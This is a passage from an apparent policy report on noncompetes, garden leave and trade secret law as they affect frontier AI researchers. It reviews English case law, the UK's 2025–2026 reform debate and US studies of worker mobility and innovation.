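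A frontier lab could say something similar about its rivals. But Nordenfelt had sold his business for a large sum, and courts are stricter when an employee makes the promise. In *Herbert Morris v Saxelby* (1916), an engineer at a maker of cranes and lifting tackle had promised not to work in that trade anywhere in the United Kingdom for seven years after leaving. The Lords refused to enforce the promise. They held that an employer may protect its trade secrets and customer connections, but not itself from competition as such. An employee may take his skill and general knowledge wherever he likes, even if he acquired them at the employer's expense.

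A lab could therefore base a noncompete on the training recipe a researcher knows, but not on her skill at choosing experiments. Employers can cite *Littlewoods v Harris* (1977), which concerned a mail-order executive who left for a competitor, to argue that they need a noncompete as well as a confidentiality clause. Lord Denning accepted that a promise of confidentiality is often inadequate, because it is hard to say which information is confidential and harder to prove that someone has used it.

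The judge assesses the clause as of the day the parties agreed to it, which can help a researcher who signed as a junior and later learned far more. Courts are likely to accept a noncompete longer than 12 months only in exceptional circumstances, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025).

English judges can delete words from an excessive clause, but they cannot rewrite it. Mary-Caroline Tillman, a senior recruiter at the executive search firm Egon Zehnder, left in January 2017 and planned to join a competitor before her six-month noncompete expired. The clause barred her from being "interested" in a competing business, which would have stopped her from owning a single share in one. The Court of Appeal found this too broad and struck down the whole noncompete. In *Tillman v Egon Zehnder*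 (2019), the Supreme Court agreed that it was too broad, but deleted "or interested" and upheld the rest. Judges may delete words only if the remaining words work without additions and the deletion does not greatly change the overall effect of the contract's restraints.

A British judge who thought a 12-month noncompete was too long for an AI researcher could not shorten it to six months. The whole clause would be unenforceable, so British employers, unlike those in Florida, have a reason to ask for shorter noncompetes.

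Tillman's six-month restriction expired nearly two years before the Supreme Court ruled. Most disputes effectively end much sooner, when the employer asks for a temporary injunction. In *Lansing Linde v Kerr* (1991), the Court of Appeal held that if a trial cannot take place until the restriction has expired or nearly expired, the judge deciding on the injunction should consider who would probably win at trial.

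### Notice, garden leave and noncompetes

An employee who resigns can face a notice period, garden leave and a noncompete, and press reports often confuse the three.

| | Is the employment contract still running? | Who pays her? | What will a court enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Yes | The employer, for her work | It will not make her work, but it may stop her from joining a rival early |
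| Garden leave | Yes | The employer, although she does no work | It may keep her from a rival if the contract allows the leave and the length is justified |
| Noncompete | No | Nobody, unless the contract provides for pay | It may keep her from a rival if the employer proves the clause reasonable |

An employee who has given notice still owes her employer loyalty, so she normally cannot work for a competitor. In *Evening Standard v Henderson* (1987), a production manager owed the London newspaper a year's notice but gave only two months' and prepared to join a rival paper. The Court of Appeal stopped him from working for the rival because the *Standard* had promised to keep paying him whether or not he came to work.

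Employers do not have an automatic right to put someone on garden leave. In *William Hill v Tucker* (1998), a senior dealer at a bookmaker had resigned to join a competitor. His contract did not mention garden leave, and the Court of Appeal found that he had a right to do his job, partly because his skills needed practice, so the bookmaker could not keep him idle for his six months' notice. An AI researcher could say the same of her skills, so a lab needs to write garden leave into the contract. The court also held that an employer seeking an injunction to enforce garden leave must justify it on grounds similar to those for a noncompete. A judge may therefore refuse to enforce a very long leave even if the employer would pay for all of it.

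### One resignation on a calendar

Suppose a researcher in London resigns at the end of January 2027. Her three months' notice runs from 1 February to 30 April, and her contract contains a six-month noncompete that starts when her employment ends. She can join a rival sooner if she spends her notice on garden leave and the contract deducts that leave from the noncompete.

| What she does during notice | Is garden leave deducted? | Noncompete ends | First day at a rival | Time away from work in her field |
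|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works as usual | There is none to deduct | 31 October | 1 November | 6 months, probably unpaid |
| Garden leave | Yes | 31 July | 1 August | 6 months, the first three paid |
| Garden leave | No | 31 October | 1 November | 9 months, the first three paid |

Many employers agree to subtract garden leave from the length of a noncompete because this makes the noncompete easier to defend, but the law does not require it. In *Credit Suisse Asset Management v Armstrong* (1996), the Court of Appeal declined to subtract garden leave automatically, though it accepted that a judge might refuse to enforce a noncompete that follows an exceptionally long leave.

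The deduction matters more with a longer notice period. If the researcher owed six months' notice and spent all of it on garden leave, the deduction would cancel the whole noncompete, and she could start at the rival on 1 August 2027. Without it, she would have to wait until 1 February 2028, a year after she resigned.

### What is known of DeepMind's terms

Most of what the public knows about DeepMind's noncompetes comes from a Business Insider article of April 2025, which relied on former employees. They described six-month noncompetes for many of DeepMind's AI staff in Britain and year-long ones for some senior researchers. One asked, "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) summarised the article and added that the noncompetes particularly affected people on important projects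 such as Gemini, Google's main family of AI models.

The complaint had become public a few weeks earlier. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft to work on AI, wrote on X that every week a DeepMind employee contacted him "in despair" to ask how to escape a notice period or noncompete. He called the practice an abuse of power and told people not to sign such contracts. De Freitas knew DeepMind from the inside, but he worked for a competitor and, by his own account, some of the people writing to him also wanted jobs, so he had an interest in shorter restrictions.

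Google replied that its employment contracts were "in line with market standards" and that it used noncompetes "selectively" to protect its legitimate interests. This confirmed that DeepMind uses noncompetes, but not how long they last or how many people have them. The figures of six and 12 months come from former employees who spoke to reporters. Fortune repeated the figures in June 2025, qualified with "reportedly", but did not independently confirm them.

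It is also unclear whether the year is garden leave or a noncompete, since TechRepublic treats the two as the same thing. A ban on noncompetes would not help senior researchers who spend the year on garden leave, because they are still DeepMind employees. It probably would help them if DeepMind instead ends their employment and then pays them to comply with a noncompete. The year could also be six months of one followed by six months of the other.

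No court appears to have ruled on a DeepMind noncompete. Six months seems defensible for a researcher who knows how Google trains Gemini. A year is close to the most that English judges usually accept, and DeepMind would have to explain why the secrets she knows stay valuable for that long in a fast-moving field. Paying her during the noncompete would weaken any complaint of hardship, but it would not make an excessive clause valid.

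Some researchers in Britain have considered moving to California, according to TechRepublic. Such a move does not always free someone from a noncompete, as Michael Hermalyn found. An English court could still issue an injunction against a researcher who had worked in London under an English contract.

Whatever their exact terms, DeepMind's noncompetes have not permanently kept its people from joining competitors. Most of those who left in the year to summer 2026 went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. It is unclear how many others stayed because they did not want to sit out six months or a year. DeepMind has also introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also reported that the data company Zeki thought stricter publication rules might have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. DeepMind's efforts to protect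 its research may therefore be causing some researchers to leave.

### How common noncompetes are in Britain

Noncompetes are common in Britain well outside AI. The Department for Business and Trade estimates that about 5 million employees in Great Britain have one, typically lasting around six months. In its February 2026 response to the department's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts*, the Competition and Markets Authority reported that 26% of workers believe they have a noncompete and another 23% are unsure. Britain has roughly 30 million employees, so 26% would be nearly 8 million people. Part of the gap between the two figures may come from asking workers about contracts they do not remember well.

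More than 40% of workers in information and communication technology, and in professional and scientific work, believe they have a noncompete clause. So do over 20% of workers in accommodation and food services, though most of them are unlikely to know any trade secrets. YouGov polling for the previous government found that 71% of noncompetes last longer than three months. Among employees who had noticed the clause before they signed, 90% did not negotiate over it, and about half said the employer had presented it as non-negotiable.

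Many of these clauses would fail in court, but employees may obey them anyway. An employee who suspects that hers is void could find it expensive to challenge, because the losing side in an English lawsuit generally pays the winner's legal costs. The department worries more about employees obeying void clauses than about the noncompetes that judges enforce. The expense matters less to a well-paid researcher, who can afford a lawyer and whose new lab may offer to pay for one, but she still has to find a lab that will risk a lawsuit to hire her six months early.

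### From the three-month cap to the working paper

Ministers have been considering reform of noncompetes for a decade. A government review begun in 2016 found such restrictions to be "a valuable and necessary tool" for employers, according to *UK Government re-opens the potential for legislating on employee non-compete clauses*, a briefing by the law firm CMS. The pandemic prompted the government to open a consultation in December 2020, and in May 2023 it announced that it would cap noncompetes at three months. It rejected both a complete ban and a rule, like those in France, Germany and Italy, that employers pay people while a noncompete keeps them out of work. The Conservatives had not enacted the cap when they lost office in July 2024.

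In a November 2025 working paper, the Labour government reopened the question and asked for views on several options that would have very different effects on an AI researcher.

A cap would shorten her noncompete, perhaps to three months. The department also floated a cap that depends on the employer's size, for example three months for companies with more than 250 staff and six for smaller ones. Start-ups could then hire from Google sooner than Google could hire from them. The department warned that people might take any cap for a standard length and assume that every noncompete below it is valid. And because a very short noncompete would be too brief to be worth challenging, employees might always comply with it, even if it was unreasonable.

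A complete ban would void her noncompete, much as California law would. A ban that applied only below a salary threshold would probably not help her, even if the threshold were £125,140, the income at which Britain's top rate of income tax begins. The department gave that figure as an example of a high threshold, and acknowledged that a ban of this kind could leave out the highly skilled people whose movement it most wanted to encourage.

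The remaining option combines a ban below the threshold with a three-month cap above it. The department noted that this option would affect technology and AI companies. The Competition and Markets Authority endorsed it in February 2026. The authority opposed a blanket ban because it thought noncompetes were more likely to support innovation in some highly paid jobs, where employers may share research plans or trade secrets. It also reasoned that people in those jobs can bargain over their terms and better afford a few months without pay.

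That last argument is about hardship to the employee, but a start-up that needs a particular researcher this month has to wait just as long however wealthy she is.

Employers' lawyers disliked the working paper for other reasons. Lewis Silkin (2025), an employment law firm, had surveyed its main clients for the 2020 consultation and found them clearly opposed to an outright ban. It argued that some businesses invest in Britain only because they can enforce restrictions on departing staff, especially those who know valuable secrets. The firm noted that the government seemed to have dropped the idea of compulsory pay, and predicted that any change was some way off because it would need an Act of Parliament.

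### The founders' letter and the Prime Minister's promise

On 29 September 2026 a group of technology founders published an open letter called "Free to Start and Scale". *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth* (Koopman, 2026) reports 22 signatories, including the heads of the voice-generation company ElevenLabs and the AI video company Synthesia, and senior figures at AI start-ups such as Recursive Superintelligence and Latent Labs. *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Inherent Labs, a start-up founded by former DeepMind staff, posted the letter.

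The founders called the movement of staff between companies "a classic collective action problem". If all the companies dropped their noncompetes, each might gain because it could hire more easily. But a company that dropped its own while its competitors kept theirs would lose people quickly and have to wait for their replacements. A law could avoid this by releasing everyone from their noncompetes at once.

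They asked ministers to curb long notice periods and garden leave as well as noncompetes, and warned that employers would otherwise turn to other ways of holding on to staff. *Burnham to clamp down on 'unfair' non-compete clauses* (Lyon, 2026) reports that finance and large technology companies often require as much as 18 months' notice. It also cites a study by the lobby group Enterprise Britain in which 87% of the heads of fast-growing companies called noncompetes a barrier to their hiring plans. The group campaigns for such companies, and a barrier can be anything from a nuisance to a lost hire, so the figure is weak evidence of the size of the problem.

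Burnham called for noncompete reform in Manchester ten days after the letter. *PM speech at the Innovation Nation Summit* (Burnham, 2026) set Britain the goal of becoming the world's leading innovation nation. *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely* (Ingham, 2026) quotes him as saying that the use of noncompetes had "gone too far" and that the government would legislate so that they were no longer "a barrier to hiring for our most promising startups and scaling firms". He also wanted people in everyday jobs to be able to change jobs freely.

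His commitment on notice periods was weaker. In the passages Ingham quotes from the official transcript, he said only that the government would "bring forward options" on the wider use of restrictive practices, though some newspapers reported that he had promised to legislate on notice periods too. Сизов reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote afterwards that the government would look at long notice periods.

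The promise on noncompetes could mean more than one thing. Parliament could ban or cap them for everyone. It could also void them only when the new employer is a start-up or a growing company, which would match Burnham's words quite closely. A DeepMind researcher could then immediately join a company with ten employees, but perhaps not OpenAI's London office. On the day of the speech, Crane (2026) concluded in *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*, a note from the barristers' chambers 11KBW, that the government clearly intended to do something, but that nobody could yet tell what.

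### The objections, and the move to paid leave

The strongest opposition came from finance. TheCityUK, which represents large financial companies, told the government that a single rule for every sector could damage one of Britain's most successful industries. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds and banks oppose UK plan to restrict non-compete clauses* reported that some leading hedge funds keep portfolio managers out of the market for 18 months to two years, and analysts for about a year. Jiří Król of the Alternative Investment Management Association, which speaks for hedge funds, said the government risked "throwing the baby out with the bathwater" to help technology companies.

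Hedge funds have much the same worry as frontier labs. A portfolio manager knows her fund's positions and trading strategies, and a competitor could profit from them within days. The industry can reasonably argue that some secrets need more than a confidentiality agreement, but it has a weaker case for two-year restrictions, which are well beyond what English courts normally allow under a noncompete.

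Employment lawyers argued that the courts already deal with abuse. *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) cites David Palmer of the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, who said that a long line of cases restricts how employers can use noncompetes. This is true of the few disputes that reach a judge, but it does not answer the department's concern about employees who obey a void clause because they cannot afford to challenge it in court.

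Ward-Brennan also predicted that companies would respond to a ban by using garden leave more. In a 2021 survey cited by the Competition and Markets Authority, 62% of businesses with noncompetes already used garden leave, other restrictions on former staff, or both. If Parliament banned noncompetes but left notice periods alone, a lab could offer new researchers a contract with 12 months' notice and the right to keep them away from work for all of it. The lab could then make a rival wait a year for them, as it might with the longest noncompetes that courts usually enforce.

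The Department for Business and Trade listed a move to garden leave among the possible benefits of a ban, because the employee would at least receive her salary. The regulator also recommended paid notice as a more targeted alternative. Both are right that paid leave is better for the employee, but it is no improvement for a start-up trying to hire her, so the founders wanted the same law to limit it.

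The cost of sending people home for a year should discourage most employers, but probably not a frontier lab. If a researcher earns £500,000, a year of garden leave means paying her that salary and losing her work, and the sum is small for a company that spends billions on computing. Long notice periods are also often mutual, so the employer must give a year's notice, or a year's pay, to anyone it wants to dismiss. The courts' limits on garden leave would still apply, but a researcher would benefit from them only if she refused to wait and perhaps defended a lawsuit.

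The department also expected other substitutes. Employers might rely more on confidentiality clauses, take back deferred pay from people who join a competitor, or share less information inside the company. Sharing less information internally would protect a lab's secrets but somewhat hinder its own research.

No bill appears to have been published by early December 2026. The autumn Budget offered employers "little clarity" on the noncompete promise, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*. Until Parliament acts, the common-law test applies to DeepMind's contracts. The government has not said whether a new law would cover existing noncompetes, as Washington State's ban will, or only new ones.

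## What studies find when noncompetes are allowed or banned

Economists have mostly studied noncompetes by comparing American states, or by comparing one state before and after its law changed. They find fairly consistently that people change jobs less often where courts enforce the clauses. The effects on pay and innovation are less clear, and few of the people in these studies resemble frontier AI researchers.

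### Silicon Valley and Boston

The technology companies along Route 128, a highway outside Boston, once rivalled those of Silicon Valley but had fallen well behind by the early 1990s. In her 1994 history of the two regions, AnnaLee Saxenian attributed the difference to culture. Engineers in California moved often between firms and took what they knew with them, while engineers in Boston expected to spend their careers at one large company.

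Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, accepted most of this history but argued that the law had shaped the culture. Massachusetts enforced noncompetes and California did not. Tacit knowledge spreads mainly when people change jobs, so rules about changing jobs affect how quickly it spreads. California's 1872 ban also spared the state's firms the collective action problem that Britain's technology founders complained of in 2026, although legislators did not pass it for that purpose.

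Gilson himself warned that other regions might not repeat California's success by copying its law. Firms that cannot keep an invention to themselves have less reason to invent, he argued, and whether the law's benefits outweigh that loss depends on the industry.

The legal scholars Barnett and Sichelman dispute the whole claim that California's ban on noncompetes helped Silicon Valley outgrow Boston, and the claim does have weaknesses. California's firms could retain employees by other means, such as trade secret lawsuits and deferred pay. Engineers around Boston also changed jobs and founded companies in the 1970s and 1980s. Many of Boston's leading firms made minicomputers, which lost their market to personal computers, and the region later recovered as a centre for the life sciences. The shift to personal computers probably explains more of the gap between the regions than noncompetes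 do. The ban may still have helped, but a comparison of two regions cannot show how much.

Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2005), in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, tested whether computer industry workers changed jobs more often in California than elsewhere. They used a monthly government survey in which people have reported, since 1994, whether they still work for the same employer as the month before. Their main sample was 2,972 college-educated men who worked in the computer industry between 1994 and 2001, in cities with a cluster of such firms. In an average month, 1.95% of them changed employers. The rate was about 1.1 percentage points higher in California, a gap equal to 56% of the average. Los Angeles and San Diego had rates similar to Silicon Valley's, which points to a statewide cause, such as the law.

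The result is weaker than its reputation suggests. When Fallick and colleagues counted only moves between computer firms, the kind a noncompete would usually block, they found a high rate in Silicon Valley but not in the rest of California. They suspected that their industry categories were too narrow to catch every relevant move. They also found no statistically significant difference between California and Massachusetts, the two states Gilson's argument compared. Outside computing, Californians changed jobs no more often than other people, even though the ban covers them too. The survey did not record who had signed a noncompete, so local culture could still explain some of the difference.

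### Michigan legalises noncompetes by accident

A change in a state's law provides better evidence, especially if nobody asked for the change. Michigan had banned noncompetes since 1905. In 1985 its legislature revised the state's antitrust law and repealed the statute that contained the ban. More than twenty pages of legislative analysis never mention noncompetes. A Michigan lawyer later recalled, "We backed our way into it." After other lawyers noticed the repeal, the legislature added a reasonableness test in 1987 but did not restore the ban.

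*Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008) used patents to follow 98,468 inventors who had worked in Michigan or in one of ten other states that did not enforce noncompetes. It counted a job change when an inventor's successive patents belonged to different companies. It then compared the change in mobility in Michigan with the change in the other states. This method, called difference-in-differences, is meant to cancel out any national trend.

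After 1985, inventors in Michigan became 19.8% less likely to change jobs compared with inventors in the other states, excluding those at car companies. That figure comes from a draft, and later accounts of the same research give smaller ones. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022) cites 15.4% from the published article, while *Non-compete Agreements*, a review of the field by Marx and Fleming, reports 8.1%. Job changes do seem to have fallen, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

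Specialists were more affected. In the draft, inventors whose work was one standard deviation more concentrated in a single technical field had a further 12.4% drop in mobility. This makes sense because a programmer with general skills can find work at a company that does not compete with her old one, whereas most firms that want a speech-recognition scientist are competitors, and someone who knows how to train frontier language models has even fewer options.

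Michigan's inventors did not clearly change jobs less often than they had before 1985. Their mobility levelled off for some years while mobility in the other states kept rising. The study's estimate therefore depends on those states being a good guide to what would have happened in Michigan without the repeal. Patent data also leave out anyone who changes jobs and never patents again.

Some inventors responded by leaving Michigan. In *Regional disadvantage?*, Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) looked for inventors who had changed employers and moved to a state that did not enforce noncompetes. Before the repeal, 0.24% of the Michigan patents in their matched sample indicated such a move. Afterwards, 0.32% did, while the rate in the comparison states fell from 0.20% to 0.13%. Among Michigan inventors with an above-average number of collaborators, the rate more than doubled, from 0.21% to 0.51%.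 The effect was also stronger among inventors whose patents attracted many citations.

This result held without the people who moved to California, and without Michigan's declining industries. There was no effect when the analysis treated Ohio as the state that had changed its law, or among people who moved to another state but stayed with the same company, whom a noncompete would not affect. So the increase in emigration was probably real. It was large in relative terms, but such moves were very rare.

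The repeal may also have hurt those who stayed. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) found that technical professionals in Michigan became more likely to switch industries after the repeal than similar workers elsewhere, and that those who switched earned less, presumably because their old skills were worth less in their new jobs.

### Hawaii bans them for technology workers

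Hawaii, by contrast, banned noncompetes from July 2015 in employment contracts at technology businesses, which it defined as firms that earn most of their income from software or information technology. Other industries in Hawaii could still use them, so Balasubramanian and colleagues could compare Hawaii's technology workers both with other workers in Hawaii and with technology workers in other states. Combining the two comparisons removes the effect of anything else that affected the whole Hawaiian economy or the whole technology industry at the same time.

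Before Hawaii's noncompete ban, about 9.1% of the state's technology workers left their employer in a typical quarter. The ban appears to have raised this rate by about a percentage point, or 11%, based on payroll records from the spring of 2013 to early 2017.

| Estimated effect of Hawaii's ban | Whole period | First year | Next nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of staff leaving each quarter | +0.98 points | +1.12 points | +0.68 points |
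| Pay of new hires | +4.2% | +5.5% | +1.7% |
| Pay of all staff | +0.7% | +1.0% | +0.1%, which could be chance |

The effect on pay faded quickly. The high number of departures in the first year is also odd, because the ban applied only to new contracts and most staff still had their old ones. Some may have wrongly believed that the law voided those too. According to Economic Innovation Group's *The Effects of Noncompete Agreement Reforms* (2023), the law also banned clauses that stop people from recruiting former colleagues, so some of the departures may have come from teams leaving together. Hawaii is also a small state far from employers elsewhere, which limits what can be inferred about Seattle or London.

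Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore also looked at careers in 30 states between 1991 and 2008. Eight years after starting a job in a state with average enforcement of noncompetes, technology workers had held about 8% fewer jobs and earned 4.6% less in total than similar workers in a state with no enforcement. States differ in many ways besides their noncompete law, so this comparison is less convincing than the one from Hawaii, but it covers far more people and a much longer period.

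Other studies reach different results on pay. Some find that chief executives and doctors with noncompetes earn more where courts enforce the clauses more strictly, perhaps because people with good lawyers can negotiate higher pay in return for signing. An AI researcher with several offers can likewise ask for more money if she learns about the clause before she accepts.

Workers can also bargain over things other than pay. Washington State enforces noncompetes only above a salary threshold, so researchers can compare workers just above it with those just below. *A Test for Jumps in Metric-Space Conditional Means* (2025) made this comparison for 2020 to 2023 and found that work-from-home arrangements changed abruptly at the threshold. Workers above it were also more likely to work in or move to another state, much as Michigan's inventors had been. Working from home was an unusually important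 part of job offers in those years because of the pandemic.

Austria banned noncompetes for lower-paid workers in 2006, and afterwards more of them moved directly from one job to another, often to better firms and for higher pay (Young, 2024). The Competition and Markets Authority cited this research in its response to the Department for Business and Trade. Of the workers studied in this literature, lower-paid Austrians are among the least similar to frontier AI researchers.

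### Patents, start-ups and investment

Governments care more about whether noncompetes help or harm innovation than about how often engineers change jobs. Defenders say a company will spend more on research if its staff cannot take the results to a competitor. Critics reply that new companies need experienced people and that ideas improve when they circulate.

Most of the evidence on new companies favours critics of noncompetes. In a 2011 study described by Marx and Fleming, Samila and Sorenson compared the effects of extra venture capital in different places. Investors choose promising regions, which would distort a simple comparison, so Samila and Sorenson used changes in the investment returns of university endowments, which put more money into venture capital after a good year whatever the prospects of local start-ups. Extra venture capital produced fewer patents, new firms and jobs in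 states that enforced noncompetes than in states that did not, even with California excluded.

*Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) compared states that had changed their rules over several decades. An average-sized move towards stricter enforcement led to 16% to 19% fewer patents over the following ten years. Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, because a company that can stop its staff from leaving may prefer to keep an invention secret.

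*The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship* (Jeffers, 2024) found that when states strengthened enforcement of noncompetes, established firms that depend on skilled staff invested more in equipment and other physical capital, while fewer new firms entered the same industries. Noncompetes seem to give existing companies the confidence to invest, but they also protect those companies from start-ups their own employees would have founded.

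### Training and shared secrets

The best argument for noncompetes is that they may make employers more willing to train staff and share secrets with them. An employer that pays to train someone loses the benefit if a competitor hires her the next month, so it may not train her at all. *A Review of the Economic Evidence on Noncompete Agreements* points out that staff work better when they know the firm's secrets, but that without a noncompete they can take those secrets elsewhere or use them to demand a raise. A cautious employer may therefore tell them less. In a frontier lab, this would mean splitting research into compartments, with teams repeating each other's failed experiments.

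Fallick and colleagues built a simple model of this trade-off for an industry in which several firms race to design the same component. One firm finds the best design, and everybody else's staff move there to build it. With more firms in the race, the winning design is better, but each employer has less reason to train people who will probably leave. If there are *g* firms, and a worker who moves keeps a share β of the value that her skills and her new employer's technology produce together, then adding firms raises output per worker only if

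β > (*g* − 1) / (3*g* − 1).

With five firms, the worker's share must exceed 4/14, or about 29%, and the threshold never rises above a third however many firms there are. Workers who keep a large share have a reason to acquire skills themselves, which makes up for some of the training their employers no longer pay for. Frontier researchers, who can get very high pay when they move, may well be above the threshold. The model is highly simplified, though, and it measures total output without accounting for any preference for keeping a design secret.

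Mark Garmaise tested the training argument on senior executives of listed American companies, using changes in noncompete law in Texas, Florida and Louisiana. Marx and Fleming report that firms invested more in their executives' skills where enforcement was stricter, as defenders of noncompetes predict. But the executives invested less in their own skills, and the companies spent less on research and development. Garmaise's explanation was that people who cannot take their skills to another employer have little reason to improve them.

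The argument about secrets remains plausible and largely untested. Economists can study patents and payroll records, but they rarely see how freely a company shares information with its own staff.

### Clauses that no court would enforce

All of these studies compare laws, but employees decide whether to take a job based on what they think the law is, or what they fear their employer will do. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used a survey of about 11,500 American workers to separate the effect of the clause from the effect of the law. Workers with noncompetes changed jobs less, and were less likely to go to a competitor, even in states where the clauses were unenforceable. They received offers about as often as other workers but frequently gave the noncompete as a reason for turning down a competitor. Workers who thought a lawsuit was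 likely were more likely to have turned down an offer for this reason.

The survey cannot rule out that firms ask for noncompetes from people who would have stayed anyway. But Matt Marx found the same behaviour when he interviewed 52 randomly chosen patent holders in automatic speech recognition, a field of AI where a few firms competed for rare specialists. About a quarter of those who had signed a noncompete and then changed jobs left the industry, though none of them had been sued. They described lower pay, rusty skills and lost professional contacts. One woman with a PhD and twenty years in the field ended up doing data entry.

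Few had bargained over the clause. In a separate survey of engineers, nearly 70% of those asked to sign a noncompete received it only after they had accepted the job and turned down their other offers. Almost half first saw it on or after their first day at work.

Employers have good reason to include a noncompete even if it is void. Marx and colleagues cite Garmaise's finding that 58% of the large listed companies based in California used noncompetes between 1992 and 2004. California has since required employers to tell affected staff that their noncompetes are void, which should weaken the clauses' effect. Void noncompetes probably also have less effect on frontier researchers, who can afford lawyers.

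### How far this applies to frontier AI

*AI Spillover is Different* (2025), the one recent study that deals directly with AI staff, settles little about retaining them, since its main subject is the productivity of firms that hire AI workers. It uses differences in how states enforce noncompetes to study how AI skills spread between companies, and cites an estimate that executives who sign noncompetes are about 1.8% less likely to leave in a given year. It also acknowledges that California's unusual rules could influence both AI adoption and mobility. This limitation is important because most American frontier labs are in California, the state that fits the general pattern least well.

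An average across thousands of engineers is also a poor guide to what a few hundred people will do. If a noncompete reduces departures by 10%, a large manufacturer keeps noticeably more staff, but a lab that would have lost ten of its best researchers still loses nine, and any one of them may know the technique the lab most wanted to protect.

A rich employee can also sit out a noncompete, as Rick Barry sat out his injunction. When the Microsoft executive Vic Gundotra agreed to join Google in 2006, he first spent a year out of work instead of contesting his noncompete. A frontier researcher who waited would lose time at the frontier. The speech-recognition engineers complained that two years away had dulled their skills. AI techniques date quickly, so a shorter absence could do as much damage. A noncompete may therefore deter AI researchers more than the older studies suggest.

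The studies also count the spread of knowledge as a benefit. Marx and Fleming, for example, review research which found that knowledge spreads less between firms where noncompetes are enforceable, and they treat this as bad for the region. A lab guarding its training recipe would want that effect, and so would a joint project trying to keep dangerous techniques from spreading. The emigration from Michigan is the more worrying finding for such a project. If one member state enforced noncompetes and another country with frontier labs did not, the people most likely to move there would be the well-connected researchers the project most needed to keep.

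## Confidentiality agreements and trade secret lawsuits

A researcher who leaves a California lab can join a rival immediately but may not take the lab's secrets. The lab can enforce a confidentiality agreement or sue under trade secret law, and in serious cases prosecutors may bring criminal charges. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* said that AI companies are turning to trade secret suits because they compete fiercely for engineers and have few other intellectual property protections. These suits work fairly well against people who copy files but much less well against people who use what they remember, and California courts have refused to compensate for that weakness by barring people from new jobs.

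### What an employer must prove

A researcher who signs a confidentiality agreement promises to keep company information secret and usually agrees to return or delete company material when she leaves. The agreement normally exempts information that is public or that she already knew when she joined. If she breaks it, the employer can sue her for breach of contract, but it cannot sue her new employer for breach because the new employer never signed the agreement.

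Under trade secret law, a company can sue a departing researcher's new employer as well as the researcher. Almost every American state has a trade secrets statute, and since 2016 companies have also been able to sue in federal court under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA). *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden on recent AI cases, explains that the owner must show that it had a trade secret, that it took reasonable measures to protect it, and that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used it through improper means.

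Information is not a trade secret if competitors could readily work it out. The owner also has to describe the secret precisely enough for the defendant to respond, so a lab cannot claim everything about how its model works as its secret.

The protective measures can be ordinary. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, told a court that it let only a small group see the code of its Grok model, monitored unusual downloads, and had departing staff certify that they had returned or deleted confidential material. A lab that let every employee browse its training code would have a weaker trade secret case.

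Improper means include theft, bribery and breach of a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering or independent discovery. If two labs separately find the same training trick, neither can sue the other for using it. Labs working on the same problems often find the same solutions, so a rival accused of theft may plausibly say it made the discovery independently.

A trade secret owner who wins in court can recover damages, plus up to twice that amount if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious. The owner can also get an injunction against using the secret, though not always a permanent one. In *Winston Research v. Minnesota Mining* (1965), engineers had left the company now called 3M, which made precision tape recorders, for a new competitor. A federal appeals court upheld a two-year ban on using their old employer's secrets, roughly the time an honest competitor would have needed to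 develop a similar machine. For many AI techniques, the equivalent period would probably be months.

### Secrets and skill

It is hard to separate a trade secret from the general skill an employee may take anywhere, because both are in one person's head.

The English Court of Appeal distinguished trade secrets from less sensitive confidential information in *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986). Fowler, a sales manager, had built up a company's business selling fresh chickens from refrigerated vans. He left to set up a competing service, and several colleagues joined him. The company sued over their use of what they knew about its customers, routes and prices, and lost. Under the court's ruling, employees must keep trade secrets secret even after they leave. They must also keep less sensitive confidential information secret while employed, but may use it later if it has become part of their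 own skill and knowledge. Judges consider how sensitive the information is, whether the employer stressed that it was secret, and whether it can easily be separated from information the employee is free to use.

The easiest case for a lab is one in which a researcher copies its source code to a personal account before she resigns. The code is unpublished and clearly distinct from her own skills, and the download probably left a record. She may be liable simply for copying the code without permission, even if she never opens the file again.

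Suppose a departing researcher copies no files but remembers a hyperparameter, a setting that engineers choose before a training run. One example is the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. In most of the United States, it makes no legal difference whether she memorised the number or copied it. In *Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker* (1999), Washington State's Supreme Court held that insurance agents who had memorised confidential client information were as liable as if they had taken a written list.

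The lab would have a reasonable claim if the value was unusual, unpublished and took months of expensive experiments to find. It would have almost no claim if the value fell within the range that any competent engineer would try. In cases between these, she may not know whether she is remembering the old lab's number or using her own judgment about what tends to work. Her new colleagues could also find a good value with small test runs, and it would then be very difficult to prove where the number came from.

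Knowledge that an approach failed, which lawyers call negative know-how, can also be a trade secret. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state statutes, gives the example of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work.

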